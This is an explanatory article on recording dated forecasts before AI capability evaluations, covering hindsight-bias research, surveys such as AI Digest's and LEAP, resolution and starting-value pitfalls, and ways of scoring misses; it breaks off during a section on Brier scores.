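# Recording Predictions Before AI Capability Evaluations: Methods, Track Record and What the Misses Reveal

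## Why record a prediction before an AI system is tested?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. It may be a set of exam questions graded by a program, a software task that takes hours, or a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the system's help. A recorded prediction is a forecast of the test's result, written down and dated before the forecaster could know it. Once the result is known, anyone can compare it with the forecast and see where the forecaster was wrong about AI.

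Recording predictions before a test is an older practice than AI evaluation. *Predicting Social Science Results*, by Evans, Toussaert and Imai, traces it to the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who collected predictions for his obedience experiments in the early 1960s and later described them as a standard for judging how much had been learned from an experiment. The paper identifies 104 social-science papers from 2015 to mid-2023 that report forecasts of their own or other studies' results. Much of the evidence on why such records are useful comes from that literature.

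### Benchmarks and the forms of a prediction

Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can take the same test. The blog Planned Obsolescence described two well-known benchmarks in 2023. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, drawn from sources such as practice university entrance exams, and random guessing scores about 25%. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests and is not multiple-choice. The computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%.

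Other evaluations are harder to define precisely. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and works through long tasks. Their results also depend on the software around the model and the closed environment in which it runs, so a forecaster needs to know the set-up as well as the name of the model. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge.

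Suppose five colleagues want to predict what percentage of a benchmark's 500 problems a new model solved. They all know that the previous model solved 35%. A sixth colleague has run the test and is keeping the score in an envelope. The five write down 38%, 41%, 44%, 47% and 50%.

Each of them has given a single number, which is the simplest form of prediction. Leila, who wrote 44%, could have said more. She could have given a range, such as being 80% sure that the score lies between 38% and 50%. She could have given a full distribution, which divides 100% of probability among all possible scores: 10% for anything below 38%, 40% for 38–44%, 40% for 44–50% and 10% for anything higher. Or she could have answered a yes-or-no question with a probability, for instance a 3% chance that the model solves more than 60% of the problems. The single number will show how far off she was and in which direction,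 but only the other forms show whether she had thought such a miss possible. (How organisers put these questions to people is a subject of its own.)

### What a prediction can be about

If the score already exists but is hidden from the forecaster, later events cannot change it, so a miss can only come from a wrong idea of the model or the test, or from chance in the run. The forecaster can also check the prediction quickly. The main danger is a leak, because a forecaster who has heard a rumour about the score is no longer predicting it independently.

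Leila's team could instead have predicted the highest score that any system will reach on the benchmark by the end of next year, like the MATH and MMLU forecasts that Planned Obsolescence discussed. Such a forecast depends not only on one model's abilities but also on how much companies spend on training, which new methods they find, and whether anybody runs the benchmark and publishes the score. If the forecast fails, there are more possible causes. For example, a forecaster who was right about what the methods can do might still have been wrong about budgets.

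A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if something else happens first. For example, the team might ask how likely it is that, if the model scores above 60%, novices with access to it will complete a laboratory procedure they could not complete alone. If the model scores 50%, the forecast no longer applies and cannot be scored. It is still useful because it makes people commit to what a test result would mean. The link between test results and real-world ability needs checking. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that evaluations before release do not always predict how systems behave in the real world.

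### Hindsight bias

If the five colleagues opened the envelope without first recording their predictions, they might misjudge whether the score surprised them because of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe this bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured it in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Since only one outcome can be true, three of those four groups received a false report. All the groups were to judge in the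 light of the passage. For the war, the average probabilities in one sample were these:

| Outcome | Probability from students with no report | Probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which evidence they considered relevant. One line of the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.11.

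These results could still reflect sound reasoning, because an outcome is evidence, and a person who learns that the Gurkas won may properly conclude that they were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff acknowledged this and designed two further experiments to address it. In the second experiment, 80 students read the passages with an outcome attached and were told to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really had not known it. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students, who had not been told the outcome, had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. So the students could not remove the effect of the report from their judgment, even when instructed to, and they credited other people with the same false foresight.

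A study of real forecasts is closer to the situation of Leila's team. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Weeks or months after the visits, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given. The remembered estimates implied that the students had seldom been very surprised by what happened.

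The size of the bias is still disputed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two failed, including a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), also titled *Hindsight Bias*, which found an effect of only 0.12 among 431 Brazilians. However, that study used the short historical passages and did not test people's memory of their own forecasts, which matters most here. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that the bias has appeared in many experimental and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. A dated, written prediction is therefore a better safeguard than intending to avoid the bias.

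### The case for predicting research results

Scientists encounter this effect when someone calls their findings obvious. *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) examined this complaint and found that people who had learned an experiment's result thought it more likely to recur than people who had only imagined that result. According to FORRT's entry on the paper, a later team replicated the finding with 608 participants and an effect size of 0.40 standard deviations.

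In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed collecting forecasts of research results before the results are known. They argued that researchers already judge results by how surprising they are, but only after seeing them, when hindsight has distorted their memory of what they expected. Forecasts collected beforehand would show which findings depart from what a field believed. Over time, researchers would also learn whose forecasts deserve weight and could use those to choose which experiments to run. The three economists set up a public website, the Social Science Prediction Platform, to collect such forecasts.

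A result that contradicts a recorded prediction still needs interpreting. Vivalt noted in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* (The Conversation) that a surprising result may point to a fault in the study or, if the study was sound and others can repeat it, to a fault in what people believed. For example, an unexpectedly high AI score can mean that the model is better than people thought, or that the test questions were in its training data.

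Their proposal also concerned null results, or findings of no clear effect, which journals rarely publish and readers tend to dismiss. Researchers usually test whether an estimate differs from zero. With forecasts in hand, they can also test whether it differs from what experts expected. Suppose forecasters expect an AI assistant to speed up a job by 30%, and a trial finds a change of zero, give or take 10 percentage points. This is a null result, but it rules out the forecast.

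Recording predictions may not make people value null results more. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists descriptions of hypothetical studies, varying at random whether the main effect was large or near zero, and whether experts had predicted a large effect, a negligible one, or nothing at all. The economists rated the null studies' chance of publication 14.1 points lower. The penalty grew by a further 6.3 points when experts had predicted a large effect, making the null result a surprise. This is the reverse of what DellaVigna and colleagues had hoped. One of the hypothetical studies suggests a partial excuse. In it, a grant to poor students raised graduation by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, where experts had predicted 5.7. Both zero and the experts' figure are within two standard errors of that estimate, the usual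 threshold, so the study could not have shown that the experts were wrong. A prediction makes a null result informative only when the study is precise enough to distinguish the predicted effect from zero.

### Blind spots

In the office example, the sixth colleague opens the envelope. The model solved 62% of the problems, so all five forecasts were too low, by 24, 21, 18, 15 and 12 percentage points.

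The five forecasts averaged 44% and differed from one another by at most 12 points. Before anyone knew the score, the team could see how much its members disagreed, and Leila might have asked the colleague who wrote 50% what she had overlooked. But only the result could show that the group as a whole was wrong, with an average that missed by 18 points. The mean squared error of the five forecasts was 342, of which 324 (18 squared) came from the shared error and only 18 from the differences between forecasts.

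The two parts respond to different remedies. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, often very well. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, 208 experts predicted the results of 15 experimental treatments, and the average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. But averaging does not remove errors that the forecasters share, a point that *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) draws from work on combining forecasts. If Leila's team had recruited fifty more colleagues who thought as they did, the average would have stayed near 44%.

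A blind spot is an error in one direction, shared by many forecasters and traceable to a common assumption. If four of the colleagues had predicted about 60% and the fifth 38%, the fifth would have made an individual mistake, and the team would have had no blind spot. Bad luck is harder to rule out. With 500 problems and a score near 62%, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 2 points, so that choice can hardly explain an 18-point gap. The team can also rerun the test to see whether the score holds. Even so, the five misses are not independent evidence, because anything unusual about this model affected all five forecasts. Repeated misses in the same direction, on different models and tests, would be much better evidence of a blind spot.

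In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from 100 projects on their platform, 66 of which had results, and found that forecasters on average expected larger effects than the experiments produced. Sometimes the predictions suggest the assumption behind an error. Evans, Toussaert and Imai describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world to see how many people would try to return them. Economists predicted that 69% would, whether the wallet held no money, about 13 dollars or about 94 dollars. The true rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists apparently assumed that the amount of money would make no difference, but people tried to return the fuller wallets more often.

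Leila's team can look for their common assumption in the reasons they wrote next to their numbers. Suppose all five wrote that the new model would fail at long calculations, as the old one had, but the new model can write and run small programs. That may be the assumption they shared, and the team can check by comparing the two models on the problems with long calculations and on the rest. If the unexpected gains are mostly on the long calculations, that would support this explanation, but if they are spread evenly, the five were wrong about something else.

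An error of this kind is worth looking for because people can correct it. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts' forecasts of company earnings, points out that systematic bias is easier to observe and correct than other sources of inaccuracy. But the correction has to fit the cause. If the team just added 18 points to its next forecast, and the next benchmark involved no calculation, the forecast would probably be too high.

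## How are predictions collected?

An organiser chooses a target, writes rules for judging the outcome, tells forecasters about current AI performance, asks for numbers and reasons, and keeps the answers until the result is known. A mistake at any step can later make it look as if forecasters held a wrong belief about AI.

Most of the well-documented faults come from two surveys. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran the first from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents predicted scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, along with OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models are, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions and early results, and the research organisation Epoch AI later analysed the final results. The second is the Longitudinal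 Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years.

### The target and the resolution rules

Whether AI will be "good at programming" by December is too vague a question to score, because everyone can claim afterwards to have been right. The highest score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, is a better target, but people can still disagree about which scores count. In their survey, Binksmith and colleagues did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for its new model o3 in December 2024, because it was the best of five attempts. They accepted only single attempts, since programmers at work do not usually have the hidden tests that show which attempt succeeded. Yet for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, they accepted the best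 of 128 attempts, provided that the attempts cost less than human experts would. Both rules are defensible, but a forecaster who does not know which one applies can miss by several points even after judging AI's abilities correctly.

Resolution means deciding what the outcome was, and its rules must also cover what happens if the source of the answer changes or disappears. LEAP's question on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is a good model. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the score comes from Epoch AI, which built the benchmark. If Epoch AI alters the problems, FRI will pay for a test on the original ones. If nobody has published a score in the last year, FRI will decide with at least three outside experts, and it may adjust or disqualify a score that a model reached because the problems were in its training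 data.

One question in AI Digest's survey lacked such protection. It asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI would rate a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as "high" under its safety framework by the end of 2025. OpenAI replaced that framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues announced that they could no longer resolve the question. The final results that Epoch AI published nevertheless give the answer as yes, which makes the median forecast of 30% a considerable miss.

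Forecasters can misread even a carefully worded question. LEAP's organisers asked how much classroom time American schoolchildren would spend with AI teaching tools, but dropped the question from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. A small trial in which a few people explained the question back to its author might have revealed the ambiguity.

### The starting value

Organisers usually show forecasters the current figure, or starting value, so that everyone begins from the same facts. Many people then extrapolate from it, and any error in it passes into their forecasts. Both surveys showed figures that were out of date, or that became so while people were answering:

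| Question | Value shown | Newer value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | OpenAI announced o3 during the survey |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | The same announcement |
| Cybench (40 cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 45% | The organisers did not know of a US government test of an earlier model |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | about $6.4 billion | OpenAI's figure was from August 2024 |
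| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists (LEAP) | 2% | 4.1% | The researchers behind the estimate revised it |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success (LEAP) | 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours | The evaluator METR added a new model days before the survey closed |

The o3 announcement had the largest effect. The median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. AI Digest updated its starting values several weeks after the survey opened, so early and late respondents were in effect answering different questions. Binksmith and colleagues handled this well by publishing the two groups' forecasts separately, and the later ones were generally higher. But according to Epoch AI, some respondents who predicted slow progress on SWE-bench Verified were still using the old starting value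 of 55%.

A stale starting figure can explain part of the miss on the revenue question. Many respondents wrote that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year. Tripling the stale figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, while tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the correct figure would have removed about a third of the error for someone who expected revenue to triple. The rest came from the growth rate. In the LEAP case, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of work hours in 2030. That was nine times the figure they were shown but about four times the revised one, and nobody knows whether the experts had the level or the multiple in mind.

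A starting value should also follow the same rule as the outcome. The 71.7% for o3 was new, but AI Digest would not have accepted it as an answer. LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025, gave 19% as the best FrontierMath score, lower than the 24% AI Digest had shown half a year earlier. The figure was lower because LEAP used only Epoch AI's own tests, while AI Digest had estimated its figure from OpenAI's announcement.

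Forecasters also need to know the highest possible score. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code the AI starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible. The survey page listed an estimated ceiling for each of the seven tasks. These ceilings average 1.82, but some respondents predicted higher scores. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit. However, the ceilings were estimates of what people could achieve in a week, and the same page put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0, so a forecast of 1.9 did not contradict the page.

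LEAP's software is meant to reject impossible answers, such as percentages above 100. Its organisers also raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, because the record was already 19% and could not go down. They report that all such checks changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts. Sending such a forecast back to the forecaster would be even better than correcting it, since someone who predicts a lower record has probably misunderstood the question.

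### Who answers

AI Digest found its respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. A miss by this group is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. All the questions were optional, as they are in the 2026 edition announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The medians for two questions may therefore differ only because different people answered them.

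LEAP's organisers chose their panel more deliberately, inviting people whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. They identified these people using citation counts, conference papers, contributions to leading models and the staff lists of policy institutes. By the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, whom FRI recruited for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

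A panel can be unbalanced even when the invitation list is not, because some groups reply more often than others. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The organisers gave under-represented groups more weight to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed. Weighting corrects only for measured traits, however. If the laboratory employees who replied were more cautious about AI than those who did not, giving their answers more weight would increase that bias.

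LEAP surveys have opened roughly every six weeks on average, although FRI describes the project as monthly. The eighth opened on 20 April 2026, about ten months after the first. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey.

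These payments reward people for taking part, and LEAP adds prizes for accuracy. FRI bases the prizes on proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if only the top few forecasters win a large sum, an exaggerated forecast can be a better gamble than an honest one. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, used a simpler scheme, offering a fixed payment for any forecast that fell within set bounds of the result. That rewards people for naming the range where the result is most likely to fall, which may not be near the average of what they expect.

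### Ranges and reasons, before any discussion

For most numerical questions, LEAP's experts give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which are the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. On work hours in 2030, the median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. The three numbers let an analyst separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Across LEAP's first three surveys, the two contributed about equally to the total variation.

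AI Digest's respondents seldom gave written reasons, or rationales, for their forecasts, which makes their misses harder to explain. The revenue question was about annualised revenue, which is the current rate of sales projected over a year. A respondent who took it to mean the total for 2025 would have answered too low. Epoch AI looked for this mistake in the 33 available rationales. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full-year total, and 22 were too vague to tell. This is weak evidence that most people read the question correctly. One extra question about the starting value and growth rate each person had used would have produced much better evidence.

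Discussion can improve forecasts, but forecasters should first record their answers privately. Once people have talked, their forecasts are no longer independent, and an analyst cannot tell whether ten people shared an assumption from the start or took it from the most confident speaker. Discussion suits longer projects. FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, took 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of deliberation in four months and rewarded persuasive rationales as well as accuracy. If organisers of such projects save the forecasts from every stage, they can also measure what the discussion changed.

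### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. No benchmark can determine which scenario is closest to reality, so the organisers planned to let the panel decide. The survey asked each forecaster what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The first version of the report presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

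In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal objected that a share of votes is not a probability, and credited another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the error. titotal's example is a panel of 57 people. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 49 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it does not. The expert should then expect an average of 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 votes. That is 37% of the panel (titotal gives 35%), compared with the expert's 23% probability of rapid progress. LEAP scores this type of answer by squared error, so 37% would be the expert's best answer.

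Readers also can't infer from a forecast of the panel's vote how likely the forecaster thinks rapid progress is. A forecaster who answers 50% may expect the panel to split evenly whatever happens, or may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and that everyone will recognise it if it happens.

The respondents may not have noticed the difference either. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The footnote in the original report described yet another question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. If the organisers could confuse the versions, many respondents probably did too, in which case the 23% mixes answers to different questions.

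FRI corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design because they wanted a question they could eventually score, and they trusted the panel's collective judgment in 2030 more than any individual's. They also noted that the report's five main findings rest on many other questions. These are fair points, but the 23% still isn't the probability that readers wanted. titotal suggests asking each person directly for their probability of each scenario and, since those answers can't be scored, adding questions about the panel's vote that can be.

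Bouchard raised a separate problem in a comment on the post. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, which some forecasters do not expect by 2030. Respondents only had to name the best match, so people who expected far less progress could still choose "slow". A reader who sees 28% for the slow scenario may therefore wrongly conclude that everyone on the panel expects at least that much progress.

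### Conditional questions

In August 2025 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot study of conditional forecasts run with FRI. Eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The organisers defined this as "effective compute" growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in method.

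The participants then gave the same probability on the supposition that AI had reached certain results:

| Supposition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Neither group expected to learn much from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected one by 2027.

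An expected test result cannot raise a forecast much, because an event's overall probability is an average of its probability with the result and its probability without it, weighted by how likely the result is. If someone thinks a score is 90% likely and acceleration 20% likely, the probability of acceleration given that score can be at most 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 22%. An evaluation team that wants to learn what would change forecasters' minds should therefore ask about results the forecasters consider uncertain.

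Participants also forecast extreme social events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecasts were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Asking both groups to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, perhaps partly because they imagined different things. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached general human-level ability, while the superforecasters were divided on this.

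With so few people, the medians are unreliable. Even if the eight experts had been a random sample of all AI experts, a symmetric 95% range for the median of the whole profession would have to span all eight answers. They were not a random sample, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results only suggestive. The pilot can show that some people's disagreement depends on a particular test result and can reveal badly defined terms before a larger survey, but it cannot establish what AI experts as a group believe.

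### Locking the answers, revealing the result and asking again

Each forecast needs a date because the information available to forecasters changes from week to week. LEAP's panelists may edit their answers for a short time after a survey opens, and the analysis uses the final version. Some panelists skip questions about which they have inside information. The simplest protection against leaks is to collect forecasts before the result exists. Franzoni and Stanaj did this in February 2026, when they invited predictions about a trial that would run until mid-March.

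A forecaster who changes their mind should add a new dated forecast and leave the old one in place. An author at METR did this on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). They published predictions for the year on 14 January and wrote a month later that the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative. The January numbers are still available, so readers can see how quickly the author's view changed.

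The result used to score a forecast may later be corrected, or may cover only part of the question. Epoch AI's analysis first gave the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, as 66.3%, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the correction doubled the miss from 6.3 points to 12.6. The RE-Bench question covered all seven tasks, but it was resolved at 1.13 using a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. The median forecast of 1.1 looks almost perfect, but nobody knows how the model would have done on the other two tasks, or whether newer, untested models would have scored higher.

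Asking the same people again shows whether new evidence has changed their minds. LEAP first repeated a question in April and May 2026, nine months after the original. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Limiting the comparison to people who answered twice matters because the number of experts completing the survey had fallen by 23% between the first wave and the second. If the more sceptical experts had left, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

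### A protocol for an evaluation team

A team that is about to test a model can do all of this in an afternoon:

1. Write down the exact target: the model version, the tools it may use, the attempts per task, the budget and who calculates the score. State what will happen if part of the test fails to run.
2. Ask two people who will not be forecasting to explain the question back, and rewrite it if they disagree.
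3. Measure the previous model under the same rules. Show its score with the date, along with the lowest and highest possible scores.
4. List the forecasters and their backgrounds, and exclude anyone who has seen early results.
5. Ask each person privately for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and for a few sentences of reasons, including the starting value and the rate of improvement they assumed. Add one conditional question about a result that the team considers uncertain.
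6. Date the answers and send a copy to someone outside the team. If important news arrives before the test, keep the first answers and collect a second set.
7. Run the test and publish the score next to the forecasts. If someone later corrects the score, show both versions.
8. Have each forecaster write an explanation of their own miss before reading anyone else's, and then ask the same people to predict the next model's score.

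## How is the size of a miss scored?

In the office example, Leila predicted that the new model would solve 44% of the problems, and it solved 62%. Whether that is a large miss depends on the scale of measurement and on how sure Leila was of her number. The measures below capture different aspects of a miss, and on real forecasts about AI they often give different misses the worst score.

### Points, log-odds and ratios

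The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. Leila's is 62 − 44 = +18 points, and the plus sign means AI did better than she predicted. Averaging signed errors over many forecasts can reveal a shared bias that absolute errors would hide.

Measuring a miss in percentage points has a weakness, because some points are harder to gain than others. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has solved a fifth of the problems it used to fail, while one that goes from 85% to 95% has solved two-thirds of them.

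Log-odds allow for this. The odds of a score are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, and the log-odds error is the difference between two natural logarithms:

log-odds error = ln(outcome ÷ (1 − outcome)) − ln(forecast ÷ (1 − forecast))

For Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks in AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median forecast was 62%, or odds of 1.63. The outcome was 82%, or odds of 4.56. The odds were 2.8 times as high as predicted, and the logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03. The same calculation for other questions in the survey, with the forecasts and outcomes that Epoch AI published, gives this:

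| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 | −1.18 |

Forecasters missed OSWorld by almost twice as many percentage points as SWE-bench Verified, but the two misses are equal in log-odds. The miss in the last row is only 1.4 percentage points, but in log-odds it is the largest in the table, because forecasters expected about three times as many worried Americans as there were.

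Log-odds are usually the better scale for comparing benchmarks, since models have nearly solved some and barely made progress on others. But log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so a forecast of 100% can't be scored unless it comes true. They are also sensitive to faulty questions. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors. If 10% are impossible to solve, the highest possible score is 90%, and the forecast of 88% was for a nearly perfect result. Measured against that maximum, the miss grows from −0.55 to −1.60 and becomes much worse than the one on Cybench. With a maximum of 95%, it is −0.78.

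Revenue has no maximum, so the natural measure of a miss is the logarithm of the ratio of outcome to forecast. The survey's median revenue forecast for three AI companies was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, which gives ln(30.4 ÷ 16) = +0.64. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains this measure for infections, which also tend to grow by multiplication. If a quantity grows exponentially, the error in its logarithm equals the error in the predicted growth rate times the length of the forecast.

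Scoring by plain differences also favours forecasters who predict too little growth over those who predict too much. Suppose revenue quadruples from $6.4 billion to $25.6 billion. One forecaster predicted that it would double, to $12.8 billion, and another that it would grow eightfold, to $51.2 billion. Both were wrong by a factor of two, but the low forecast missed by $12.8 billion and the high one by $25.6 billion. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from a European COVID-19 project on a log scale, the rankings of the forecasting models changed. Models that had missed the start of a wave did worse, and models that had failed to predict the fall after a peak were penalised less than before.

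### How sure was the forecaster?

A forecaster who gives a range has said how large a miss would surprise them. The standardised error uses this by dividing the signed error by the forecast's own standard deviation:

z = (outcome − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation

Leila was 80% sure that the score lay between 38% and 50%. If her beliefs followed a normal curve, that range implies a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so her miss was 18 ÷ 4.7 = 3.8 standard deviations. A colleague who also predicted 44%, but with an 80% range from 24% to 64%, would have missed by 1.2 standard deviations.

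The choice of scale also matters for predictions of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra published predictions on Planned Obsolescence, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

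Time horizons have grown by doubling, so a log scale suits them. On that scale, the forecast's 20th and 80th percentiles, 15 and 40 hours, are ln(40 ÷ 15) = 0.98 apart. Those percentiles are 1.68 standard deviations apart on a normal curve, so the standard deviation is 0.98 ÷ 1.68 = 0.58. An outcome of 100 hours would lie ln(100 ÷ 24) = 1.43 above the 24-hour median, or about 2.4 standard deviations. In plain hours, it would be 5.1 standard deviations above the median. Under the forecast, the chance of an outcome at least that high is about 0.7% on the log scale and less than one in a million on the plain scale.

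Even the 0.7% depends on an assumption, because three percentiles don't determine the shape of the curve beyond the 80th. A curve with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) can pass through nearly the same percentiles and put the chance of 100 hours or more at about 3%. An analyst has to ask for a 95th or 99th percentile to learn how strongly a forecaster ruled out extreme outcomes.

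The same calculation can be expressed as the quantile at which the outcome fell, which is the probability the forecaster gave to that value or anything lower. For 100 hours it is 99.3% under the normal curve. One such number is hard to interpret, but a collection of them can be used to test the stated probabilities. If those are right, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose plotting these quantiles as a histogram. A cluster of outcomes at the upper end would mean forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, while clusters at both ends would mean their ranges were too narrow.

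Very vague forecasts can pass a quantile check. Someone who always gives the historical spread of outcomes will produce a flat histogram of quantiles without knowing anything about the case being forecast. A quantile also doesn't show how far beyond the forecast range an outcome fell. For example, an outcome of 150 hours would raise Cotra's quantile only from 99.3% to 99.9%.

### Probabilities of a single event

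For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a probability p that the answer is yes. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores.

One group of forecasters gave 2.3% to a mathematical milestone that AI later reached, and another group gave 8.6%. Their scores were these:

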